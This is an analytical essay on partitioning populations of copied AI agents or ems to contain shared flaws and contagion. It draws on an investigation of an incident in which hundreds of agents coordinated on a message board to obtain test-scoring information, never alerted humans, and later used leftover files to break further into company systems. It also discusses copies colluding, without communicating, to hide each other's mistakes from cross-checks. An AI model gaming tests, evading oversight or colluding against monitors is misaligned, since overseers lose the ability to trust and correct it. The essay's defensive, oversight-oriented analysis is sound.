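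Some agents risked or gave up their own task to get information for the group. Recruiters looked for volunteers who had little time left and sometimes pressured them. One agent agreed even though it could have kept working for much longer. This resembles the self-sacrifice that Shulman expects in superorganisms. However, several volunteers believed they had already lost their chance to pass the test, so they gave up less than it might seem. An operator still shouldn't rely on a copy's interest in its own task to keep it out of a shared failure.

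Contact with each other occasionally restrained the agents. One asked on the board whether it could email an outside researcher, and dropped the idea after another objected on ethical grounds. More often, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that tried. Some saw no easy way to do it, and others thought it wasn't their job. Isolated copies therefore need an obvious way to report a problem to a person, and training that encourages them to use it.

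### Why activity fell, and what the agents left behind

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. All 11 agents that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by then. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. The attack had produced little that helped the agents with the test. Activity had fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

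Short runs may therefore limit a failure before anyone notices it. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July. But the decline is poor evidence that such outbreaks end by themselves, because the agents might have continued if their runs had not ended.

The agents' files also remained in the store after the agents had stopped running. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found these files and used them to break further into OpenAI's own systems. The failure spread from one model to another without the two groups having to run at the same time. Giving each batch of agents a new store would have prevented it from spreading this way.

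OpenAI removed the store from the research environment after discovering the incident. By 26 August it was also requiring high-risk agents to run in isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network barriers, and was isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents could still reach. The changes to services may matter most for partitioning, because agents in separate containers are not partitioned if they can write to the same service. High-risk agents may still use a cached internet service for some work, and OpenAI doesn't say whether each agent has its own.

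### How far to trust the findings

The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable. Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the board and 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI had selected with a simple text search for agents that used the board. Their AI assistants traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in those transcripts, so very few participants are probably missing.

The evidence about what the agents did, and especially why they did it, is weaker. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The estimate that 700 agents joined the attack depends on the model's classifications. It also examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and reported that 97 joined to get information about how the test would be scored and 21 to help other agents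 or the group. The investigators had no time to check these motives carefully. They had already found errors in the model's other work, some of which they had initially missed, and they warn that the model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Both are risks of using a reviewer from the same clan. A model from another company could repeat the analysis, and people could check a random sample of its classifications.

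OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential material from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say the removals didn't matter to their conclusions except where noted. They had no access to the main model, so they couldn't test how it behaved in other conditions. Their transcripts came only from agents that had reached the board, so they couldn't compare these agents with the tens of thousands that never appeared there.

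### Whether the agents joined because they were copies

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on one internal OpenAI model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The internal model also accounted for 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts from the board, or 90 percent, so its copies would have made up most of the attackers even if agents on both models had been equally likely to join. Their share of the attackers therefore doesn't show that a common origin made them join.

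There are several other possible explanations. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and many of the agents faced impossible tasks. They also found a board where others were already offering help. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar boards among other companies' agents, so the behaviour isn't unique to this model. If training agents to work together was the main cause, an unrelated model with similar training might have joined just as readily. The firm could then reduce the risk by changing how it trains its copies, without replacing the clan.

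The two models in the incident give only a hint of how a mixed population would behave. If 5 percent of the 700 attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, that is 35 agents, or 29 percent of the 122 GPT-5.6 Sol agents on the board. The same calculation gives 62 percent for the internal model. But these figures rest on rounded estimates, and in a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) describes the 5 percent as a share of the activity, which may not match the share of agents. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents may also have started at different times or had less time to work. And since both models came from the same company, even a reliable difference between them would be weak evidence about how unrelated clans would behave.

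A controlled experiment could answer the question better. Researchers could give several groups of agents the same tasks and shared service in a closed environment, with some groups running on a single model and others on a mix of models from different companies. They would also need a single-model group for each model in the mix, since a mixed group might do better only because it contained fewer copies of the model most likely to join.

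## Shared flaws, and whether a partition should hold one clan or several

The accountants would have misread the new tax form however many sealed offices the firm had divided them among, because they all share the same flaw. The firm might do better with accountants from several clans, since a different mind may read the form correctly. It would then have to decide whether to give each clan its own office or mix them.

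### Why more copies don't dilute a shared flaw

Nagaraj and Lee calculate how much harm a shared flaw causes in bad years. In the worked example for their Theorem 2.4, each agent causes ordinary harm of 0.15 on average, in arbitrary units. There is also a 3 percent chance of a shock that adds 1 to the harm from every agent at once. The expected harm per agent is therefore 0.15 + 0.03 × 1, or 0.18.

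They then look at the average harm in the worst 5 percent of cases. In a very large fleet, the ordinary harm averages out to 0.15, so the worst cases are the ones with the shock. The shock happens in 3 percent of all cases, or three-fifths of the worst 5 percent, so the average harm there is 0.15 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.75. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shock, the figure would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew. The shock keeps it near 0.75 however many agents there are, and sealing them into partitions makes no difference.

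Using several clans does change the result if their flaws are independent. In the next table, each clan still has the 3 percent chance and does an equal share of the work. The first row is Nagaraj and Lee's case, and the other rows are new calculations.

| Number of clans | Chance that at least one clan has a shock | Average harm in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 11% | 0.43 |
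| 16 | 39% | 0.29 |

The expected harm is 0.18 in every row. With more clans, the firm has partial failures more often and total failures much less often.

### Pressure that reaches every office

Even unrelated clans can get worse at the same moment. In Theorem 2.18, Nagaraj and Lee assume that every agent runs on a different model and that the agents share no flaws. As in their model of deadline pressure, each agent takes on a fraction of its peers' average harm, 10 percent in normal conditions and 60 percent in bad ones, which occur 3 percent of the time. Average harm is then 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17, in normal conditions and 0.15/0.4, or about 0.38, in bad ones. Over the worst 5 percent of cases it averages 0.29, which is 0.12 above the expected harm.

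Dividing the agents into groups that meet bad conditions independently narrows this gap, but slowly. The gap is 0.023 with 16 groups and 0.011 with 64, so quadrupling the number of groups only roughly halves it.

Nagaraj and Lee call it a conjecture that agents defer to one another more under pressure, and say that no experiment has tested it. They describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee that gives some reason to expect AI agents to defer less than people do. The agents followed their own information in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for financial professionals. However, agents told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when that was profitable. How much agents defer therefore depends partly on the operator's instructions.

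### Several starting failures at once

A shared flaw can also set off contagion in many partitions at once. Suppose only 16 of the firm's 10,000 accountants receive the confusing form, and each misreads it and teaches the misreading to colleagues. The S/m cap on damage does not apply here, because it assumes one starting failure and there are 16.

If the 16 forms land at random among 16 offices, the chance that a given office gets none is (15/16)^16, or 36 percent. About 64 percent of the offices, or ten of them, therefore get at least one, and some get two or more. With b = 2, some of these starting failures die out, so about nine offices have a large outbreak and the firm loses about 45 percent of its copies. It would have lost 5 percent from a single starting failure, and an undivided firm would have lost about 80 percent.

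More partitions still help in this case. With 64 offices, the same 16 forms reach about 22 percent of them, and the expected loss falls to about 14 percent of the firm. This works only while there are few starting failures compared with the number of offices. If 1,000 accountants received the form, each of the 64 offices would have about 16 of those accountants, and almost no office would escape.

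### Acting alike without a channel

Copies can also cooperate without exchanging anything. Imagine that the firm seals two offices and has one accountant in each check the other's returns. Both have made a mistake that they would rather hide. Each can report the other's mistake or keep quiet, and her reward depends on what both do:

| | The other keeps quiet | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps quiet | 3 | 0 |
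| She reports | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Reporting gives her a higher reward whatever the other accountant does, so two strangers would probably both report, and the firm would find both mistakes. But if the other accountant is her copy, she may reason that they will both make the same choice. They would then get 3 each if they keep quiet or 1 each if they report, so she keeps quiet. Her copy reasons the same way, and the firm finds neither mistake.

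The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named this kind of reasoning "superrationality" in 1983. He thought it should work even between strangers, if each knew the others were equally rational. When he put a game with these payoffs to 20 friends, 14 chose the selfish option. Copies have a much better reason than Hofstadter's friends did to expect each other to make the same choice.

Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound. Causal decision theorists object that she should report, because her choice has no effect on the other accountant, who may already have decided. Evidential decision theorists reply that her choice is strong evidence of what her copy will do. The firm needs to know which argument its accountants find convincing, but it doesn't need to settle the dispute.

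An accountant who accepts the evidential argument doesn't need to be certain that her copy will choose as she does. If the two make the same choice with probability m, keeping quiet gives her 3m on average and reporting gives her m + 5(1 − m). Keeping quiet is better when m is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Copies who have been diverging for some time could still make the same choice that often.

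The accountants never send a message, so a firebreak cannot stop them. The firm could have another clan do the checking, which would probably lower m. It could also change the rewards. If each accountant got more than 3 when both reported, reporting would be the better choice even for perfect copies.

Copies can use the same reasoning to open a channel. An accountant who wants to leave a message for her copies can ask herself where she would look for one, and they may look there too. The reasoning can also help the firm when a firebreak cuts off an office in an emergency, because the copies inside may correctly guess what the copies outside are doing and keep their work compatible with it.

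### One clan in each office, or all of them

Suppose the firm employs four clans of 100 accountants and has four offices that each hold 100 people. It can give each clan its own office or put 25 members of every clan in each office. If a shared flaw makes one clan fail, the firm loses a whole office under the first arrangement and a quarter of the staff in every office under the second.

Whether mixed or separate offices are better depends on how many working accountants an office needs. If 75 are enough, all four mixed offices stay open, but only three separate ones do. If an office needs 80, all four mixed offices close, while three separate ones stay open.

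The choice also depends on whether the firm cares more about the average or the worst case. The next table assumes that each clan independently has a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, and that the failures overlap in time.

| Arrangement | Working accountants an office needs | Average number of offices open | Chance that every office closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clans | Any number up to 100 | 3.60 | 0.01% |
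| Mixed clans | 50 | 3.99 | 0.4% |
| Mixed clans | 75 | 3.79 | 5% |
| Mixed clans | 80 | 2.62 | 34% |

Mixing keeps more offices open on average if each can work with 75 accountants or fewer. But mixed offices all lose the same share of their staff, so they all stay open or all close. A firm that could never recover from closing every office should therefore separate its clans, unless its offices can work with very few people. Spare staff can change which arrangement is better. With 108 accountants instead of 100, a mixed office would still have 81 after losing one clan, so it could stay open if it needed 80.

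Mixing has two benefits that these numbers don't measure. The accountants who remain in a mixed office still know its clients and can teach the replacements, while a separate office that loses everyone loses that knowledge too. And when only one clan misreads a form, members of the other three may notice that their colleagues' figures look wrong.

### How many clones foresters plant

Foresters face a similar choice when they plant clones, which are groups of trees grown from cuttings of a single parent. If one tree in a clone is susceptible to a pest, so are the others. *On Numbers of Clones Needed for Managing Risks in Clonal Forestry* (Bishir and Roberds, 1999) cites the 1970 United States maize crop as a warning. About 85 percent of it carried genetic material outside the cell nucleus that came from a single ancestor. This uniformity helped a new and very damaging strain of leaf blight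 evolve and spread.

Sweden and West Germany responded to the danger in forests by requiring a minimum number of clones, from 20 to over 100 depending on the species and other considerations. But according to Bishir and Roberds, Libby's model of 1982 had suggested that more clones could sometimes mean more risk. The same thing can happen to the firm. If each clan again has a 10 percent chance of failing, and the firm must close when it loses more than a quarter of its accountants, the risks are:

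| Number of equal clans | Chance that the firm must close |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 20 | 1% |

With two or three clans, losing any one closes the firm, so each extra clan adds another way to fail. With four, the firm closes only if at least two fail. Diversity therefore protects a firm only if it has enough clans to keep operating after losing one.

Libby's rule of thumb is to plant many clones if the expected loss is less than the forester can accept, and otherwise only a few, or even one. Bishir and Roberds explain it with coins. Someone who wins a prize for getting less than 70 percent heads should toss the coin as many times as possible, because the share of heads will settle near half. If the prize requires less than 30 percent heads, they should toss once and hope for tails. Similarly, when the expected loss is more than the forester can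 accept, a plantation has its best chance with a single clone, which might turn out to be resistant.

Bishir and Roberds tested more than 400 combinations of conditions in a computer model. The number of clones needed ranged from one to over 100, but exceeded 40 in only 4 percent of the results. This fits the theoretical argument in their *Limit theorems and a general framework for risk analysis in clonal forestry* (1997) that risk is unlikely to change much beyond about 30 or 40 clones. British Columbia's regulations suggest between 10 and 30.

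Bishir and Roberds found that Libby's rule was accurate only when the number of pest attacks didn't vary. They also modelled only one kind of pest, and they think the best number of clones is probably never extremely small when a forest faces several kinds. Accountants meet many kinds of confusing forms and dishonest clients, so the case for a single clan is weaker still. If Hanson is right that about a thousand em clans would do most of the work, an employer could easily hire from 30 of them. An operator of AI models may struggle to find 30 good models that really differ from each other.

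Foresters also choose between planting clones in separate blocks and mixing them tree by tree. They can fell and replant a block that fails, whereas losing a few clones from a mixture leaves gaps all over the forest. If the trees die young, their neighbours may grow into the gaps. Gaps probably matter less for a firm of copies, which can replace a failed accountant much faster than a forester can replace a tree.

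### Mixed rice and contagion between clans

A large field experiment in China gives better evidence about whether mixing can slow contagion than Bishir and Roberds' model, which doesn't include disease spreading from tree to tree. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu and colleagues, 2000) reports the experiment, in which farmers in Yunnan province planted rows of susceptible glutinous (sticky) rice among more resistant hybrid varieties to reduce blast, a fungal disease. Five townships did this in all their rice fields in 1998, and ten did so in 1999. The researchers compared the mixed fields with control plots of a single variety.

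Blast was 94 percent less severe on the susceptible varieties in the mixed fields, and those varieties yielded 89 percent more. The farmers had stopped using fungicides by the end of the two years. Blast spreads by spores, and a spore that lands on a resistant plant usually fails to infect it, so the disease reaches fewer susceptible plants.

Part of the higher yield may have had another cause. According to ECHOcommunity's summary of the experiment, the glutinous plants were taller and may have caught more light in the mixed fields. The summary also says that some of the combinations Zhu and colleagues tested did not control blast. The experiment shows that a well-chosen mixture can work very well, but it gives no reason to expect the same from every mixture.

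The effect of mixing clans of copied minds depends mainly on how easily a failure crosses from one clan to another. Suppose b = 2 in a single-clan office, and a wrong rule passes between members of different clans only a fifth as often as between copies. In an office with equal numbers from four clans, a failed accountant passes the rule to 0.5 members of her own clan and 0.1 members of each of the other three. This makes b = 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1 for a large outbreak. In this example, mixing four clans keeps b below 1 whenever the rule crosses between clans less than a third as often as it spreads within them.

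But mixing also exposes every office when a whole clan fails at once. The failed accountants may still be at their desks, recommending their wrong reading of the form. Nagaraj and Lee give an equation for outbreaks in which a fixed share of the group starts out affected. Adapted to the four clans, it gives these approximate results for the firm's 400 accountants:

| Event | Copies that fail in separate offices | Copies that fail in mixed offices |
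|---|---|---|
| One accountant picks up a wrong rule | 64 on average | 5 on average |
| One whole clan misreads a form | 100 | 170 |

Mixing reduces the loss from an individual mistake by about 59 copies and increases the loss from a clan-wide failure by about 70. It therefore lowers the average loss if individual mistakes are at least 20 percent more common than clan-wide failures, which seems likely for most work. But if the wrong rule spread between clans as easily as within them, mixing would have no advantage against individual mistakes, and a clan-wide failure would reach almost 350 of the 400 copies.

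Persuasion may be closer to that second case, so mixing clans probably does more to stop technical failures than to stop persuasion. Mixing would also weaken the transfer of hidden traits when the firm trains AI models on work from the same office.

### How different the clans have to be

All the calculations with several clans have assumed that their flaws are independent. A small amount of overlap can remove most of the protection. If four clans each have an independent 10 percent chance of failing, all four fail together one time in 10,000. If half of each clan's risk comes from a textbook they all learned from, all four fail together about 5 percent of the time, or 500 times as often.

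AI models from different companies overlap a good deal. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement if models chose wrong answers at random | Actual agreement |
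|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 13% | 42% |
| Helm | 71 | 33% | 60% |

Unrelated minds would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues don't compare the models with people, so it is hard to say how much of the models' agreement comes from similar training.

Choosing models from different companies helped only modestly. When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they were about 7 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more likely if they had the same basic architecture. Two models of average accuracy with neither in common still gave the same wrong answer about 40 percent of the time. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions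 both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A firm could therefore buy from two suppliers and still get what is nearly a single clan.

More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A firm that uses the best model from each company may therefore get less protection than one that includes a slightly weaker model that makes different errors. For example, suppose an accountant gets ten forms in 100 wrong. A reviewer who also gets ten wrong, including eight of the same forms, will let those eight errors through. A weaker reviewer who gets 20 wrong but shares only three of the accountant's errors will let three through, although she may also raise more false alarms. When Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers, the markers overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted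 wrong answers that they would have given too.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who ranked job applicants with randomly chosen AI models and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, although the employers never communicated. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3 percent. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, so even independent employers with good judgement would have rejected many of them. But an applicant whom the models misjudged would have had little chance of finding an employer who judged her differently.

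Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models. The correlations were just as high without the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. If the three models' errors are about the same size, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8 percent, compared with 42 percent for three forecasters with independent errors.

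For people, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites earlier research that puts the correlation between forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. This is only a rough comparison because the human figure comes from different forecasts. Unforeseeable events also make sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even without a shared flaw. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies. If more accurate models still tend to make more similar errors, the errors of newer models may be even more alike.

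Em clans would probably differ more, because each would start from a different person. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, averaging forecasts from three clans would reduce the typical error by about 32 percent. But employers would choose ems for the same abilities and might train them from the same books, so three clans of accountants could share more errors than three people picked at random.

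Before a firm decides how to mix its clans, it can measure how much their flaws overlap. It could have each clan separately work through the same few thousand old returns, and count how often two clans make the same mistake. This would reveal only the flaws that the old returns trigger, so the firm should add some unusual forms written for the test.

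## Permanent barriers and barriers that close on an alarm

A firm can keep the barriers between its offices closed all the time, or it can leave them open and close them only when somebody notices a failure. With the barriers open, the offices keep sharing what they learn until the alarm sounds, so they avoid most of the drawbacks of separation. But a barrier left open helps only if it closes before the failure crosses it.

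### The race between a failure and the alarm

Suppose a wrong rule starts with one accountant in a very large office, and the number of failed copies doubles every ten minutes. Each failed copy has one chance in a thousand of passing the rule to another office before the barrier closes. If n copies have failed by then, the chance that the rule has escaped is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the odds change:

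| Time from first failure to closing | Failed copies | Chance that the rule has escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 | 0.8% |
| 1 hour | 64 | 6% |
| 90 minutes | 512 | 40% |
| 2 hours | 4,096 | 98% |

After two hours the rule has crossed about four times on average, so the barrier closes with failed copies on both sides. Nagaraj and Lee's S/m limit on the damage no longer holds.

Copies may also run faster than the people who supervise them. If ems think ten times as fast as their supervisor, she would have to notice the failure and close the barrier within six minutes to keep the chance of escape at 6 percent. If they think a thousand times as fast, she would have less than four seconds, so only an automatic alarm could work.

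Smaller offices make a slow alarm less dangerous. In an office of 1,000 copies with b = 2, a large outbreak stops at about 800, so the chance of escape never rises above 55 percent, however late the barrier closes.

### How fast a defence against internet worms must be

Computer worms are programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, usually through a flaw that all the machines share. In July 2001 the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated a similar worm to find out how quickly a defence would have to react.

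Each infected computer in the simulation tried ten random internet addresses a second. There were 360,000 vulnerable computers among about 4.3 billion addresses, so an infected computer took about 20 minutes on average to find one. Infections therefore doubled about every 14 minutes at first, not much slower than in the accountants' race.

Moore and colleagues tested two defences, and counted each as a success if no more than 1 percent of the vulnerable computers were infected after a day. The first blocked all traffic from each computer known to be infected. It succeeded if it reacted to each infection within 20 minutes, before the average infected computer infected another, which is the threshold b = 1 again. The second recognised the worm's code and blocked it wherever it came from. It could take up to two hours to react, because a single update stopped every infected computer at once.

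The firm could likewise isolate each accountant who believes the car rule, or block every message that contains it. Blocking messages should allow more time, but only if the filter can recognise the rule. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm changed its code for every computer, blocking messages that contain the code would work no better than isolating infected computers. Similarly, accountants could get the rule past a filter by each explaining it in their own words. Closing all of an office's cross-links avoids this problem, but also stops useful messages.

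Faster worms leave much less time to respond. If each infected computer tried 100 addresses a second, defenders had to block known sources within 3 minutes or filter out the worm's code within 18 minutes to keep infections to 10 percent. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering had to start within about 2 minutes.

These results assume that every computer takes part in the defence. Moore and colleagues also simulated filters on only part of a realistic map of the internet. With a two-hour reaction time, filters at the edges of 75 percent of networks still let the Code-Red worm reach more than a quarter of the vulnerable computers. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept it below 5 percent, because so much traffic passed through them. Filters at the 100 largest covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks. But a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red reached 18 percent of the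 computers within a day, even when the filters reacted in under a second. A firm should therefore start with the services that carry most of its traffic, and look for forgotten channels before it pays for a faster alarm.

The average outbreak is also a poor guide to the time available. After four hours without defences, the simulated worm had infected 55 percent of computers on average, but at least 80 percent in the fastest twentieth of runs. Moore and colleagues judged defences by these fast outbreaks, and the firm should do the same. Their simulations leave out recovery, so they probably overstate the spread in a clan whose copies often correct one another.

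### Power grids that split in an emergency

Engineers can divide a failing power grid into separate "islands", each with its own generators and customers. Vittal (2014) describes this as a last resort and draws the boundaries to match supply and demand as closely as possible within each island. Similarly, an office that may have to close itself off from the others needs resources to keep working alone, such as its own tax tables and somebody with authority to sign returns.

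Such separations have a mixed record. On 8 September 2011 the loss of a power line overloaded other equipment in the south-western United States, and an automatic scheme cut San Diego off from the network to its north. According to an order by the American energy regulator, FERC (2014), this separation contributed to the shutdown of two nuclear units and ended in a complete blackout of San Diego and Baja California in Mexico.

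FERC/NERC (2012), a joint inquiry by the regulator and the body that sets reliability standards, found that automatic equipment disconnected up to 75 percent of the San Diego utility's load within 1.3 seconds. The island still collapsed, mainly because generators also shut down. The utility's own analysis afterwards indicated that the island should have survived, and the inquiry's simulation came close to the real events only after investigators added the generator failures that had occurred. A firm's plan for closing its offices can likewise look sound but omit something an office needs, so the firm should practise closing them during ordinary work. The inquiry also recommended regular studies of what happens when a separation scheme operates by mistake, as IEEE Spectrum's *San Diego blackout report has a familiar ring to it* reports.

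Separation may have protected neighbouring countries during the blackout of 28 April 2025. After the grid in Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe, protection devices disconnected the alternating-current lines to France, according to S&P Global. Spain and Portugal lost all power, but TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* mentions only short disturbances in a small area of south-west France. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting causes, including poor voltage control. Disconnecting the lines did not remove those causes, and closing an office would likewise not correct the accountants inside it.

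### The cost of false alarms

Grid protection sometimes acts when it shouldn't. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives a misoperation rate of 4.3 percent for the western region of the North American grid, and Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives nearly 6 percent for another region in 2024. Unnecessary disconnections are by far the most common misoperations, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*. But WECC considers a failure to disconnect more serious, because the fault then stays on the system longer.

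Even frequent false alarms could reduce a clan's output less than permanent separation would. Suppose each of a firm's ten offices has one chance in a thousand of a false alarm in any working hour. Over 2,000 working hours a year, the firm has 20 false alarms. If each closes every barrier for a day, the offices are separated for 8 percent of the working year. If sharing between offices adds 2 percent to output, false alarms lose the firm 0.16 percent, while permanent barriers lose it the full 2 percent. But if there is only one real outbreak a year, 20 of every 21 alarms are false, and a tired supervisor may start to ignore the alarms.

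Short, automatic closures reduce this problem. *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2003) proposes isolating a computer as soon as it looks suspicious and releasing it soon afterwards, even if nobody has inspected it. In the paper's example, an infected computer spreads the worm for five seconds on average before the detector notices, then spends ten seconds in isolation. It is isolated two-thirds of the time, so the worm spreads at about a third of its former speed. A healthy computer with two false alarms a day loses only 20 seconds. Isolation alone slows the worm without stopping it, but if somebody also cleans the infected computers, the slower spread can bring b below 1. Zou and colleagues tested the idea only in simulations, with an assumed rate of detection.

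Expecting a closure can also change how people behave. China introduced automatic halts to stock trading at the start of January 2016 and suspended them within days, after they had stopped trading twice. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that the halts caused a wave of selling. The regulator denied that they were the main reason for the fall in share prices, but accepted that they had done more harm than good. Researchers disagree about whether traders hurried to sell before a halt. Accountants who expected their office to be closed off might hurry to send out unchecked work, so the firm should close the barrier without warning.

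One closure can trigger others. On 24 August 2015, safeguards delayed the start of trading in many American shares. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, prices of funds holding those shares then fell so fast that they set off 1,278 trading halts. Business Recorder adds that the halts may have slowed the market's recovery. In a firm, a closed office stops answering questions, and an alarm set off by silence could then close the offices waiting for those answers.

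### When the alarm does not ring

A warning is useless if nobody sees it. Forty-four minutes before the San Diego blackout began, a program at a neighbouring utility predicted that the loss of one transformer would overload a second. The program gave no audible alert, and the operator didn't open the page that showed the warning. When a power line failed, both transformers disconnected in less than 40 seconds.

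Failures in a clan can be harder to detect, because an accountant who believes the car rule has no reason to report it. A supervisor who is a copy from the same clan may find the rule convincing too. People may also see a warning and decide not to act, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026 when they let a test continue after finding its agents' message board.

Suppose the alarm misses one outbreak in ten, and every missed outbreak escapes. If the barrier takes an hour to close, 6 percent of the detected outbreaks escape too, so the total chance of escape is about 15 percent. Halving the closing time reduces this to about 11 percent, but even instant closing could not bring it below 10. The firm would then gain more from a second alarm that works differently, such as a person who checks a random sample of finished returns.

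The firm can also make the barrier close by default. Each cross-link would close after ten minutes unless a checker outside the office renewed it, so the link would still close if the failure disabled the checker. It would also close when the checker was merely busy, which would add false alarms. The method fails if the accountants can send the renewal themselves, so the renewal should depend on a test that a failed office is unlikely to pass.

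### Scheduled contact and delayed messages

As a compromise between permanent barriers and fully open ones, a firm can let its offices exchange notes at set times. If they do so once a week and the firm notices most failures within a day, only failures that begin in the day before an exchange are likely to cross, which is about one in seven failures. The firm would also keep much of the benefit of contact if its accountants learn like the groups that did well with occasional breaks.

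A delay on every message, like the delay on shared notes, can give the firm more time to stop a failure from spreading. If the firm holds all messages between offices for two hours and an alarm sounds one hour after the copies fail, the firm can delete every message they have sent since then before it is delivered. Urgent warnings would need a separate, narrower channel.

The firm could also limit how many new colleagues each accountant may contact in a day. Moore and colleagues say a similar limit on computers can slow a worm by up to ten times without much effect on most legitimate traffic. In the accountants' race, a tenfold slowdown would leave two or three failed copies after two hours, instead of 4,096. But the failure would still grow exponentially and would reach 4,096 copies after 20 hours if nobody intervened.

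Barriers that close on an alarm work best for failures that the firm can notice and reverse. If a single message could expose every client's secrets, the channel that could carry it should have a permanent barrier, because an alarm would come too late.

### When a closed office may reopen

An office where an error no longer appears may not have recovered. For example, the accountants may have stopped using the car rule only because no client has bought a car. Wu and colleagues point out that isolating or resetting a failed AI session can contain it without showing that it has corrected itself.

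Waiting provides some evidence. If a failed accountant makes visible mistakes at a constant rate, averaging one every three days, the chance that she makes none for two weeks is about 1 percent. If several accountants have failed, it is even less likely that they all go unnoticed. But no practical waiting period is long enough to reveal a fault that appears only with a form the office receives once a year, so the firm should also test the accountants on the kind of case that caused the failure.

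A closed office may need outside help to recover. FAU (2025) reports that after the grid collapsed in Spain and Portugal, the links to France and Morocco played a crucial role in restoring power. The first attempts to restart without outside power failed, and some lines disconnected repeatedly, according to Power Peak Digest. Digital Substation reports that the collapse took about 90 seconds, while restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A firm could keep a one-way channel into a closed office for corrections and tax tables, and let nothing out except reports to a person.

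Offices can also become inconsistent while they are cut off from each other. FERC/NERC note that the Arizona utility might have had difficulty reconnecting the line that failed in 2011, because the alternating current at its two ends was too far out of phase. Similarly, two accounting offices might have changed the same client's file in different ways, and reopening the link between them would mix the versions. The firm should resolve such conflicts before reopening the cross-links one at a time.

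### Refilling an office from saved copies

Replacing an office's accountants with saved copies may be the quickest way to restore it, but the copies may already have the fault. Suppose the firm saves every accountant each night, keeps the files for 30 days and discovers the car rule after 45 days. For accountants who failed at the start, every file the firm still has contains the rule. An older archive would be safer, though it would lack everything the accountants have learned since.

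Even a copy saved before the outbreak is as easy to mislead as the original was, and she might find the car rule in an old note on her first morning. Moore and colleagues similarly distinguish removing a worm from repairing the flaw that let it in. It took 16 days for most computers hit by Code-Red to get the repair, and thousands still lacked it after six weeks.

The firm should therefore remove the wrong notes and add a correction to the saved copy's instructions before duplicating her. It could then start a few copies in a closed office, show them the old argument for the car rule, and start the rest only if those copies reject it. If they still accept the argument, accountants from another clan may be a better choice.

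Replacing ems also raises a moral problem that replacing AI sessions may not. An accountant restored from last month's archive has lost a month of her life, and the copy she replaces may not want to end. If the mistake is only a wrong tax rule, the firm should keep the existing accountants and teach them the right one, even if the office must stay closed longer.
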